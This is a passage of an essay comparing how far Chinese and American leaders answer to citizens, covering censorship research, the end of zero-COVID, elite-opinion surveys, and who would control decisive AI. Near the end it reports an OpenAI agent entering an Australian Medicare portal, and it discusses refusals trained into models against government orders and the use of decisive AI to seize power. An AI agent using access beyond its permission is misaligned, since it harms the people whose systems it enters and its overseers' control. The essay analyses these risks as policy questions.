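Citizens can also take grievances to petition offices, and officials publish many draft laws for public comment. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in 29 provincial capitals in which about 10 percent of residents had made a complaint or suggestion to their local government. Of these, 55 percent said the government had helped resolve the problem, which is impressive if they reported accurately. But like the letters about dibao, most such contacts presumably concern how officials apply a policy, and each person complains alone.

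### What people may say and what they may organise

Chinese censors draw a similar line between individuals and groups. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could read them, then checked repeatedly whether each post was still online. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. The censors removed around 13 percent of posts, mostly within a day.

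King and colleagues wanted to know whether the censors were trying to silence dissent or to stop people from acting together. If they were trying to silence dissent, they would remove criticism of the government more often than praise. If they were trying to stop people from acting together, they would remove posts about anything that might bring out a crowd, even if the writers supported the government.

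The researchers found 87 surges of discussion and traced each to an event. They compared the share of posts that censors removed during each surge with the share removed on the same topic at other times. The share rose by an average of 27 percentage points during surges about events that might lead to collective action. It fell by an average of 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news, so a surge of posts about rising food or electricity prices drew no extra censorship. Even harsh criticism of leaders didn't make a post more likely to be removed.

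The censors deleted posts about crowds even when the crowds were not opposing the party. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation sent people in Zhejiang province rushing to buy it, and the censors deleted posts about the rush. They also deleted local posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had the central government's support. King and colleagues think the censors did this because he had a record of organising people.

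*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts their theory with a 2014 study by Tai, who concluded that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both could be true, since a scandal involving top leaders might discredit the party and also bring people onto the streets. King and colleagues also collected their data before Xi Jinping became party leader, and the data don't cover posts that software blocked automatically, opinions people kept to themselves or the arrest of bloggers. Chinese people may well have less freedom to criticise the government now than those results suggest.

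If the 2011 pattern still holds even roughly, it is very convenient for the leadership. Leaders can learn from criticism which policies people dislike and which local officials are incompetent. Censorship, helped by digital surveillance, makes it harder for critics to find one another and demand change. In the county experiment, officials responded most to people who might act together, and censors try to prevent such joint action.

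Chinese citizens often protest. King and colleagues cite sociologist Sun Liping's estimate that China had 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010. Most concern local grievances such as land or wages, and some scholars think the party tolerates small protests because they reveal where people are unhappy. National protests against the leader's own policies are much rarer.

### The end of zero-COVID

For nearly three years, the government tried to eliminate COVID-19 in China. It locked down whole cities, sent infected people and their contacts to quarantine centres, and tested residents every few days. Xi took personal credit for this "zero-COVID" policy. On 26 and 27 November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in the partly locked-down city of Urumqi, crowds in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and elsewhere demanded an end to the policy. Many held up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship,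 and a small minority called for a change of regime, according to the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) reports protests in 21 provinces and on more than 200 campuses. On 7 December the government dropped almost all the restrictions.

The zero-COVID policy was already in trouble before the protests that seemed to end it, because Omicron was spreading faster than lockdowns and quarantine could contain it. Goldberg, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from 'zero-COVID'*, estimate that infections were doubling about every five days between 28 October and 11 November, while the strict rules were still in force. Official case numbers from that period are fairly trustworthy because testing was compulsory.

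The policy was also very expensive. Reuters' *Chinese provinces spent at least $51.6 billion on COVID curbs in 2022* (2023) gives a total of at least 352 billion yuan, based on provincial budget reports. Guangdong alone spent 71 billion yuan, 57 percent more than the year before. Local governments bore most of the burden while they were losing income. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, reports that their revenue from a category that includes land sales fell nearly 27 percent in the first eight months of 2022, and that the national economy barely grew in the second quarter. In January, CNN (2023) quoted the state news agency Xinhua's explanation for the policy change, that the virus had become difficult to eliminate and the cost of trying was rising.

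The political calendar may also have affected the timing of the change. Xi received a third term at the party congress of 16 to 22 October, and Pei argues that the leadership didn't want to risk losing control of the virus before the congress. On 10 November, more than two weeks before the protests, the Politburo Standing Committee approved twenty measures that shortened quarantine and replaced city-wide lockdowns with narrower ones. The Spectator notes that Xinhua later dated the start of the change to this meeting. Xinhua has an obvious motive for leaving out the protesters, but the date of the meeting is a matter of public record.

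Even after the government eased the rules, its pandemic task force was still promising on 22 November that the policy wouldn't change. On 27 November a commentator in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for maintaining zero-COVID "unswervingly", writing under a pen name the paper reserves for the leadership's most authoritative messages. The next day the same commentator didn't mention zero-COVID. Pei combines this with two other clues. The head of domestic security held a meeting on 28 November about carrying out recent decisions by the party centre, and a district party committee in Hangzhou later discussed an unannounced Standing Committee meeting. He concludes that Xi probably decided to end the policy at an emergency meeting on 27 November, the second day of the protests. No official source confirms this, but the timing of the three clues is hard to explain otherwise.

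Pei thinks the leadership had already decided to leave zero-COVID gradually because of the policy's cost, its failure against Omicron and the end of the party congress, and that the protests made the exit sudden. Thornton also thinks the protests contributed to the timing, but does not treat them as the main cause. By contrast, the first explanation in Asia Society's *Breaking the Chains* is that the protests convinced the regime that zero-COVID threatened social stability. *China's Changing COVID-19 Policies*, by the economist Zhun Xu, emphasises shifts in the interests and actions of different classes.

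Without the protests, zero-COVID would probably still have ended within months, because the virus was escaping control and local governments were running out of money. If the policy had still been cheap and effective, protests of the same size might well have failed. Pei points out that the actual protests can't have involved very large numbers of people and that the party could have crushed them quickly. So the protests probably had a large effect on when and how the policy ended and a much smaller effect on whether it did.

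The public got a rapid end to lockdowns, but the leadership otherwise did as it liked. It had done little to prepare hospitals and still refused to approve Western mRNA vaccines. The national insurance scheme didn't cover Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral drug. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that 97 percent of the population caught the virus in December, which they would expect to cause between 1.3 and 2.6 million deaths. The government reported just under 60,000, counting only deaths in hospital. Few protesters are likely to have wanted to leave zero-COVID in this way. The security chief's meeting on 28 November called for firm action against "hostile forces" and people who disturbed social order, so the leadership was preparing to punish protest even as it gave way.

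### Shanghai, six months earlier

In the spring of 2022, the same leadership kept its zero-COVID policy despite obvious discontent. By March, people in China were calling for the country to live with the virus, and the spread of Omicron had cast doubt on whether the policy could work. On 17 March, Xi told the Standing Committee that "perseverance is victory". On 5 May, halfway through a two-month lockdown of Shanghai, he told the committee that the policy followed from the party's nature and principles, and called for a struggle against anyone who distorted, questioned or rejected it. In July, the Politburo said that officials must weigh the policy's costs in political terms.

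Guan, Guang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rally Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic and the White Paper Movement* that trust in the central government rose during the pandemic, then returned to its earlier level after the Shanghai lockdown. They argue that falling trust combined with continuing restrictions provoked the November protests. Wan (2025) used national survey data and a collection of 226 protest incidents in *What Were the True Demands of the “Blank Paper” Protests?*, and found widespread dissatisfaction with the zero-COVID policy but intact trust in the central government. The two findings are compatible if people lost the trust they had gained early in the pandemic but kept the trust they had before it.

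Between May and November, the congress ended, infections spread across the country, local finances got worse, and discontent turned into protests in many cities at once. Because so much changed, comparing the two moments can't isolate the effect of the protests. But unpopularity by itself was not enough to change the policy in the spring, even in China's richest city.

According to Pei, Xi's warnings also discouraged local officials from stocking up on fever medicine, vaccinating more elderly people or adding hospital beds, because any of these steps might have looked like doubt about his strategy. This is a serious problem for the idea that the party carries the wishes of the masses upwards. Officials may report honestly on how a county handles welfare claims, since that helps their superiors, but they have much less reason to tell Xi that his own policy is failing.

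### Does the party correct unpopular leaders?

Defenders of the party can reasonably argue that Chinese leaders sometimes give way to the public on policy. The leadership abandoned zero-COVID within days of the first nationwide protests in more than three decades, faster than most elections could have forced it to. According to the South China Morning Post's source, Xi acknowledged the public's frustration when he met Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, in December. In his new year address, he described differences of opinion as normal. The protests faded once the policy changed, which Wan takes as a sign that most people wanted better government rather than a new regime.

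But it does not support the claim about leaders. Xi began his third term while the policy was failing, with a new leadership team full of loyalists, and he kept his position after reversing it. Pei thinks the episode damaged Xi's image but probably not enough to threaten his political survival in the short term. By February 2023 the Standing Committee was calling the exit from the policy a "miracle in the history of human civilization". Citizens had no procedure for removing the people responsible, and any party insiders who may have wanted to remove them had not done so.

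A defender could answer that citizens don't need to remove a leader if he changes course. That answer works for zero-COVID, where the leadership had its own reasons to stop. A much harder test would be a policy that hurt the public while enriching or protecting the party, and neither the replies to welfare applicants nor the bills on agricultural insurance involve such a policy. As a last resort, citizens could revolt, as the mandate of heaven allows, but only if they managed to organise despite the censors and the police.

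Chinese citizens could find it harder to influence decisions about powerful AI than they did to influence zero-COVID. Zero-COVID was draining the leadership's budget, whereas the leadership would gain from ignoring the public on AI if it kept most of the income for itself. And unlike a lockdown, a secret order to an AI system might be carried out before people knew there was anything to protest.

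## Do American and Chinese leaders hold different values from their citizens?

The weaker the constraints on a ruler, the more it matters whether the ruler wants what most citizens want. If the person who controlled decisive AI thought that people who don't work deserve nothing, citizens who couldn't remove that person could lose almost everything.

In Verasight's *Most say the gap between the public and elite is bigger*, 67 percent of 2,000 American adults surveyed in September 2023 agreed that political differences between the people and the elite are larger than differences among the people. Surveys of elites themselves show more mixed results, which vary by elite group and issue.

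### Rich Americans and technology founders

Page, Gilens's co-author on the 2014 article about influence, worked with another researcher to combine three national surveys and identify roughly the top 4 percent of American earners. These earners were much more socially liberal than the average American and more economically conservative.

*Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, by Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013), shows how far the wealthy and the public can differ on economic policy. It describes the Chicago survey of much richer people that Enns used to check Gilens's data. Of the 83 wealthy people in the sample, 40 percent wanted a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78 percent of the public. Only 19 percent thought the government should see to it that everyone who wants a job can find one,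 compared with 68 percent of the public. The sample is small and comes from one city, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be chance. AI would raise questions like these if it replaced most workers.

Technology founders are the wealthy group most likely to produce a corporate ruler, and their views are different again. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) surveyed founders and chief executives from a database of technology companies in February 2017. Of the 4,245 people contacted, 691 responded (16 percent), and the paper analysed the responses from American citizens and residents. The typical respondent was a millionaire whose company had about 100 employees. The paper also surveyed 1,636 members of the public and 1,152 political donors in the same week.

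The founders strongly supported redistribution. Of those surveyed, 83 percent supported taxing people who earn more than $1 million a year, and 82 percent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. Only 24 percent said they would like to live in a society where the government provides only defence and police, compared with 44 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans among the public. So the common picture of Silicon Valley as libertarian was wrong, at least in 2017.

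On regulation, however, the founders resembled Republican donors. About four in five thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 33 percent of Democrats in the public. When asked to choose among four combinations of views, the founders were the only group in which a majority wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programmes without regulating business tightly.

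| Preferred role for government | Founders | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) | Millionaires (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly and redistribute | 18% | 54% | 29% | 32% |
| Redistribute without tight regulation | 60% | 36% | 35% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly without redistributing | 3% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Neither | 19% | 4% | 27% | 29% |

Founders seem to believe sincerely in markets, so their opposition to regulation may not come only from the money it costs them. To test whether self-interest explains their views, Broockman and colleagues asked half of each sample whether Uber may fairly raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether florists may fairly raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 percent approved of Uber's increase and 96 percent approved of the florists', although founders had nothing to gain from expensive flowers. Around 60 percent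 of both Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists' increase was unfair. Computer science students at Stanford, most of whom had no company to protect, were also less keen on regulation than biology students there. People who believe in markets seem to be more likely to become founders.

A founder who controlled decisive AI might therefore want to share the income generously but resist any law about how to use the system. She might also prefer her company to run the payments, since founders tended to favour privately run social programmes over government ones. The founders agreed with most of the public about who should get money, but disagreed with much of the public about regulators and unions, which are among the ways other people can restrain a company.

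They also differed from the public about whom policy should benefit. Forty-four percent said trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans, a larger share than in any other group. Someone in Nigeria or Vietnam might do better under a ruler with these views than under one who represented American public opinion.

The survey is nearly ten years old, and some prominent technology leaders have moved to the right since then. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, spent heavily to help elect Trump in 2024. Supporting a tax on all millionaires is also very different from giving up the income of a system that only you control. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is reassured by the politics of the people who run leading AI companies, and notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has long supported a universal basic income.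 He concedes that this may be posturing, but thinks their visions are too detailed for that. The visions do show that these men have thought about the subject, but they made these statements while they still needed employees, customers and the goodwill of governments.

AI researchers, a separate group from founders, differ from the public mainly in what they expect. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reported that 56 percent of about 1,000 experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. Seventy-three percent of the experts and 23 percent of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Yet more than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. If the experts are wrong about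 jobs, a ruler who relied on their advice could share the public's values and still fail to prepare for mass unemployment.

### Does being in the elite change how people think?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued in 2022 that scholars exaggerate the gap between elites and everyone else. He gathered 162 comparisons from experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. One such experiment might tell half of each group that a military strike would kill many civilians, then measure how much the news changes their support for it. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the two groups reacted differently in only 19 of the 162 comparisons, or 12 percent, after a correction for the number of tests.

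Guntermann and Lenz point out a problem with this result. If an experiment changes nobody's mind, elites and citizens will seem to react identically. They removed 23 comparisons that weren't real political tests and found that only 28 of the remaining experimental changes clearly affected the public, while 30 affected elites. Elites reacted differently in 43 percent of the cases where the public reacted, and the public reacted differently in 63 percent of the cases where elites did. There are few cases in each group, and picking out those with a clear effect may exaggerate the differences. Still, Kertzer's 12 percent is weak evidence that elites and citizens think alike.

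His second finding, about opinions, bears more directly on values. He compared answers from 5,741 American foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public in twelve surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. When he adjusted for demographic characteristics, in effect comparing the leaders with citizens who resembled them, the correlations rose to between 0.76 and 0.90. Much of the gap therefore exists because foreign policy leaders differ demographically from the public, not because their work has taught them something others don't know. In the Marginal Revolution post *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), Tyler Cowen concluded that elites argue more from the biases of their class and background than from expertise.

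This finding is a useful correction to elites who claim to know better, but it gives citizens little protection under decisive AI. If rich, highly educated people want different things from the public, and leaders usually come from that group, citizens would have to live with the whole gap, not the smaller one that remains after adjusting for demographics. The finding is more encouraging for reformers, because it implies that recruiting leaders from a wider range of backgrounds could narrow the gap. Guntermann and Lenz also found an unadjusted correlation of 0.87 between elite and public answers on a broader set of questions, so the 2016 figure for foreign policy may be unusually low.

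Surveys also support Enns's doubts about how well politicians know public opinion. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked American politicians to estimate opinion in their constituencies on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state legislators from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that foreign policy elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. According to the Niskanen Center's *elites misperceive the public*, people in general overestimate how much the public agrees with them. Politicians who misjudge opinion usually find out when they lose an election or a vote, but a ruler whom nobody could remove might never find out.

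### Communist Party members and other Chinese citizens

Ji and Jiang (2020), in *Enlightened One-Party Rule?*, found that members of the Chinese Communist Party were, on average, less authoritarian than other Chinese citizens. They combined seven national surveys covering more than 80,000 people. Party members were more supportive of equal treatment for women, checks and balances on political power, and learning from foreign ideas. This was true of members who worked for the government and of those who didn't.

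Ji and Jiang tested whether party members had told interviewers what sounded modern instead of what they believed, and concluded that false answers couldn't explain the gap between members and the public. About three-quarters of the gap arose because the party recruits educated people, who tend to be more liberal in China. Life inside the party seemed to account for some of the rest, mostly among older and less educated members.

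The education explanation fits broader research on Chinese opinion. SCCEI's *Is there a Political "Left" or "Right" in China?*, from a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy, reports that wealthier, urban and educated citizens are less nationalistic and more favourable to markets and democratic reform. Poorer and less educated citizens are more likely to support authoritarian rule, state intervention in the economy and traditional social values. So a ruler with the average party member's values would probably be more liberal than the Chinese public. Like the American founders who care about foreigners, such a ruler would be unrepresentative of citizens in a way that some people, including many Western readers, would welcome.

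Party members also disagree with one another, which the average does not show. In *Same Bed, Different Dreams*, Tang argues that the party has changed from a working-class organisation into an elitist one, and that its members fall largely into two factions. Officials may also differ from members in ordinary jobs. The Government of Canada's *Changing ideological influence in China* describes declining interest in ideology across Chinese society, but discusses officials separately. It cites a survey of 1,300 officials in Anhui province, 67 percent of whom used government-sponsored websites for information about Chinese politics.

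We can learn little from any of this about the seven men on the Politburo Standing Committee. The party has about 100 million members, so a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including even one of the seven. The leadership has also acted against the average member's apparent preference on at least one important matter. The party members in Ji and Jiang's study were more likely than other citizens to favour checks on political power, but in 2018, under Xi Jinping, China abolished the rule that limited its president to two terms.

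### What Xi says about sharing wealth

Xi's speeches are a better guide to his views than any survey of the party, though he gives them for political reasons. His fullest statement on distribution is a speech to the party's financial and economic commission in August 2021, which the party journal *Qiushi* published that October. Xi called common prosperity an essential requirement of socialism. He defined it as prosperity for everyone but said it did not mean equal incomes. He wanted a larger middle-income group, curbs on excessive incomes and more equal access to public services, and he wanted people to get rich through hard work and innovation.

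In the same speech he warned against the trap of "welfarism", which in his view supports lazy people. He said the government can't take care of everything and should concentrate on basic services and a safety net. Even when China is richer and its government has more money, he added, it must not set its goals too high or promise excessive benefits.

Xi's words suggest that his objection to generous welfare is partly moral, so he may not change his mind even if AI made China rich enough to afford it. The speech doesn't address a world in which machines do most of the work. If he applied his words to that world, he might build good hospitals and schools for everyone while refusing an unconditional income. Or he might decide that calling people lazy makes no sense when there are no jobs to do.

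His government's policies give some support to either reading. The speech called for progress on a property tax, which would fall mostly on people with expensive homes, but in March 2022 the finance ministry said that conditions weren't right for expanding trials of the tax that year. The commenter who praised Altman's views observes that when the economy slows, Xi has preferred investing in strategic industries, such as aerospace and nuclear power, to giving households more to spend. In 2025, however, China began paying families 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. The sum is modest, but parents don't have to prove that they are poor or working to get it.

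It is harder to say whether Xi differs from Chinese citizens on this. SCCEI found that poorer people favour state intervention, which suggests that many might want more help than he wants to give. But people can support state ownership and price controls while disapproving of payments to those who don't work. A good test would be to ask Chinese citizens about unconditional payments in a future without enough jobs, and compare their answers with what leaders have said and done.

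### How people reach the top

Surveys of founders or party members are a less reliable guide to rulers because rulers aren't a random sample of those groups. Each route to power favors people with certain traits, often at several stages.

Suppose that one person in ten is willing to betray an ally, and that such people are twice as likely as others to win each promotion. They would make up about 18 percent of those remaining after one promotion and about 78 percent after five. These figures are invented, and real careers are messier, but even a modest advantage at each step can make the few people at the top very different from the thousands who have been promoted only once, and most surveys of elites reach the thousands. Good traits such as patience or honesty would also become more common at the top if they helped people rise.

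In China, leaders are selected from early on, mostly by their superiors. *Seeking out the Party* (2017), a study of recruitment among university students, explains that candidates must apply to join the party and then pass an evaluation lasting at least a year. Xi Jinping spent about three decades in local and provincial posts and the central leadership before he became party leader in 2012. Such a career rewards people who can run a large administration, keep powerful patrons and avoid giving offence. It also gives superiors many chances to reject somebody reckless. But a person who hides his real views for thirty years will pass the same tests as one who agrees with the party, and nobody can easily tell which he is until he no longer has a superior.

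American presidential elections reward, among other things, the ability to raise money, hold attention and please the activists and voters who choose a party's candidate. They can also bring outsiders to power quickly, as with Donald Trump, who had never held public office before he became president in 2017. Voters see candidates under pressure for a year or more and can prefer someone they consider decent, but they know the candidates mostly through the media and campaigns designed to win votes.

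A company founder needs to persuade investors, take large risks and keep control as the company grows, but doesn't need to be chosen by voters or a party. Broockman and colleagues' study of students suggests that the selection begins before anyone starts a company, when people with a certain outlook choose the field. Running one of the few companies at the frontier of AI also requires thinking the technology could be extremely powerful and still wanting to be the one who builds it, which may reflect unusual ambition, an unusual sense of responsibility or both.

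### Does the person matter more than the country?

Some people argue that which leader controls decisive AI matters more than which country does, because the possible leaders within each country differ from one another much more than the two countries differ on average. They expect that a kind ruler in either country would use the AI mostly to help people, and that a cruel ruler in either would be a disaster.

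Leaders' personal values plausibly affect how they govern. Joe Biden and Donald Trump led the same country and disagreed about AI regulation, immigration and much else. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping led the same party, and Deng allowed private business and foreign investment that Mao had suppressed. But their records don't show how much personal values caused these differences. Deng took over when the Cultural Revolution had badly damaged the party's standing, and he needed economic growth to restore it. He also approved the use of the army against protesters in 1989. His reforms may reflect more humane values than Mao's or just a sensible response to different circumstances.

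Even if the claim is true, the country may still matter. Suppose we could score every plausible ruler from 0 to 100 on willingness to share wealth and power. The scores in each country form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average is 55 in one country and 50 in the other. Two rulers drawn at random from the same country would differ by about 11 points on average, more than twice the gap between the countries' averages. Yet a random ruler from the first country would score higher than a random ruler from the second 64 percent of the time. Rulers who score below 30, the ones people have most reason to fear, would be nearly four times as common in the second country. Many people would care a great deal about such odds when the stakes are this high.

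The example doesn't show which real country has the higher average, or whether the two differ at all. It also uses the same spread for both. If American elections let in more outsiders than Chinese promotions do, American leaders might vary more, with more very good rulers and more very bad ones. Anyone who knows who is likely to be in charge when decisive AI arrives should rely mainly on what that person is like, rather than on the national average.

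Testing the claim properly would require the same measurements for plausible rulers in both countries. Researchers can't expect members of China's Politburo Standing Committee to answer questionnaires honestly, so they would have to study behaviour, especially decisions that leaders could make alone and that gained them little. Presidential pardons come close in the United States, but Chinese leaders have no comparable public power. China has also had only a handful of paramount leaders since 1949, too few to estimate their average values with any confidence, let alone how often a terrible leader appears.

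In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth before and after national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths usually has nothing to do with how a country is doing. Growth changed markedly after autocrats died, but they found no such effect for democratic leaders. This suggests that a leader's personal qualities matter most where other people are least able to restrain him. If AI freed an American president or chief executive from those restraints, his personal qualities could matter as much as an autocrat's do now. However, growth is a poor measure of a leader's kindness, since a ruler could make a country rich without sharing any of the wealth.

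## Who would decide how decisive AI is used in the United States, and could voters check them?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build the strongest AI systems in the United States. If one of these companies built decisive AI tomorrow, its executives would be the first people able to give the AI orders. The president and the security agencies might then try to take control of it, by law or by force.

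### Who controls the companies

A chief executive usually decides how a company trains and uses its AI, and the board of directors can usually replace the chief executive. The five companies differ in who chooses the board.

| Company | Who can choose most of the board | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, on some matters |
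| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company | A large enough majority of shareholders, by changing the trust's rules |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet | No other shareholders, if the two agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds about 60 percent of the votes | No other shareholders |
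| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its owner, SpaceX | No other shareholders |

Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta, but his shares carry ten votes each. If he or Musk wanted to use decisive AI for his own ends, no vote inside his company could stop him.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each put a body with a public mission above the ordinary shareholders. OpenAI's foundation may protect the public less than it seems to, because nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board when OpenAI adopted the structure in October 2025, so they would be checking their own decisions. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company, but they choose their own successors. The public's only link to either arrangement is a weak one, through the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. They negotiated safety conditions before allowing the 2025 restructuring.

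A board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to enforce the dismissal if employees oppose it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

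### Would the government take over first?

Many people doubt that executives would still be in charge by the time AI became decisive. They compare such AI to the atomic bomb and argue that no president would let a private company keep something that could defeat the American armed forces. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would be running its own project to build it by 2027 or 2028. The companies also depend on the government for permits, contracts and help against foreign spies, so a president could put great pressure on them without sending in soldiers.

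The comparison with the bomb is weaker than it looks because the government paid for the Manhattan Project and owned it from the start, so it had nothing to seize. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's privately owned steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he couldn't do so without Congress, and he gave them back. A company could bring the same kind of case today, although Congress could pass a law that allowed the seizure.

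Officials would also have to act before they had proof that a system was decisive. By definition, no rival at home can counter decisive AI, so the army couldn't take it from its owner by force. Officials have not always taken the possibility of such AI seriously. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calls the idea that AI will soon match humans at most tasks "a distraction". That attitude seems to have changed by September 2026, when the White House asked companies to sign an accord on "super intelligence".

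A third possibility is that the government gains control without owning anything. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November 2026, during a security scandal. Five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and that they had done so by 23 November. If a president can help decide who runs Nvidia, he might not need to nationalise an AI company to influence whom its systems obey.

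Nationalisation would put decisive AI under an elected president, which is better than leaving it with an executive whom Americans never chose. But it would also give the president control of both the AI and the armed forces. While a company controls the AI, the company and the president can each refuse the other something, and nationalisation would remove that check.

### Anthropic against the Defense Department

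A dispute in 2026 showed how much the government and an AI company can do to each other today. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude for the government's classified networks and accepted every lawful national security use except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights. After months of negotiation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". By the company's account, the government had never publicly applied that label to an American firm.

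In March the government issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California found one designation invalid and ruled that it was an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

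According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but ruled that its motives didn't matter. The company had built restrictions into Claude, and the department could reasonably fear that it would add others to block work the department considered necessary. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

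Anthropic was able to refuse the department and keep its two exceptions. The department could respond by removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The government can tolerate this outcome while other companies sell models of similar quality. Decisive AI would have no substitute, so a refusal would matter much more, and the government would have a much stronger motive to overcome it.

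The company and the department were arguing in a contract negotiation about how far the state may watch its own citizens. Many Americans may agree with Anthropic's exceptions, but that would be congruence, since the public had no part in writing them. Anthropic wrote the following week that operational decisions belong to the military and that its concerns covered only the two broad areas of use.

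### Who writes the models' values?

Companies may also restrict rulers through the values they train into their models. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, under which the model should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If the training worked and nobody could undo it, such refusals might protect citizens from an executive or a president whom no institution could stop.

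Both conditions are doubtful. Training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour that developers intend, and Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and train another model. The constitution covers only the general-access versions of Claude, and Anthropic has acknowledged that some models trained for specialised purposes don't fully fit it. A citizen who reads the published text therefore can't be sure which values guide a model that a security agency uses.

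AI companies still make the final decisions when they consult the public. In 2025 OpenAI ran an exercise similar to Anthropic's, asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' responses and comparing their views with the Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected or postponed others. Participants have influence if the company would have written something else without them, but they can't make it follow the result.

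In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Companies can still sell other models to everyone else, but they may find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers. The president's officials decide what counts as neutral, and the next president's officials may decide differently. Supporters can argue that an elected president is still a more democratic judge of neutrality than a technology company.

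The Washington ruling makes this harder for companies that want their models to refuse some government orders. The judges cited occasions when Claude had allegedly refused government requests, even though Anthropic had later resolved those problems. To the department, a refusal that protects citizens from an unlawful order looks much like a supplier interfering with its customer's work. The department has some reason to worry, because a company that can train a model to refuse unlawful orders can also train it to refuse lawful ones it dislikes. A law listing the orders a military AI must refuse would address both concerns better than a company's own rules, but Congress would have to write it.

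### What the public can't see

Companies use new AI systems internally before they release them, a practice researchers call internal deployment. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months the public had no access to the company's strongest language model. OpenAI spent much of that time testing the model for safety, and such a delay is often sensible. But an executive who meant to misuse decisive AI would have no reason to release it.

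California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of a danger that voters can't see. Officials also depend on the company's own assessment.

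Even when a company reports a problem with its AI, it knows about the problem before the government does. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. Somebody using decisive AI to take power might need less time than that, although ten days isn't long for an investigation.

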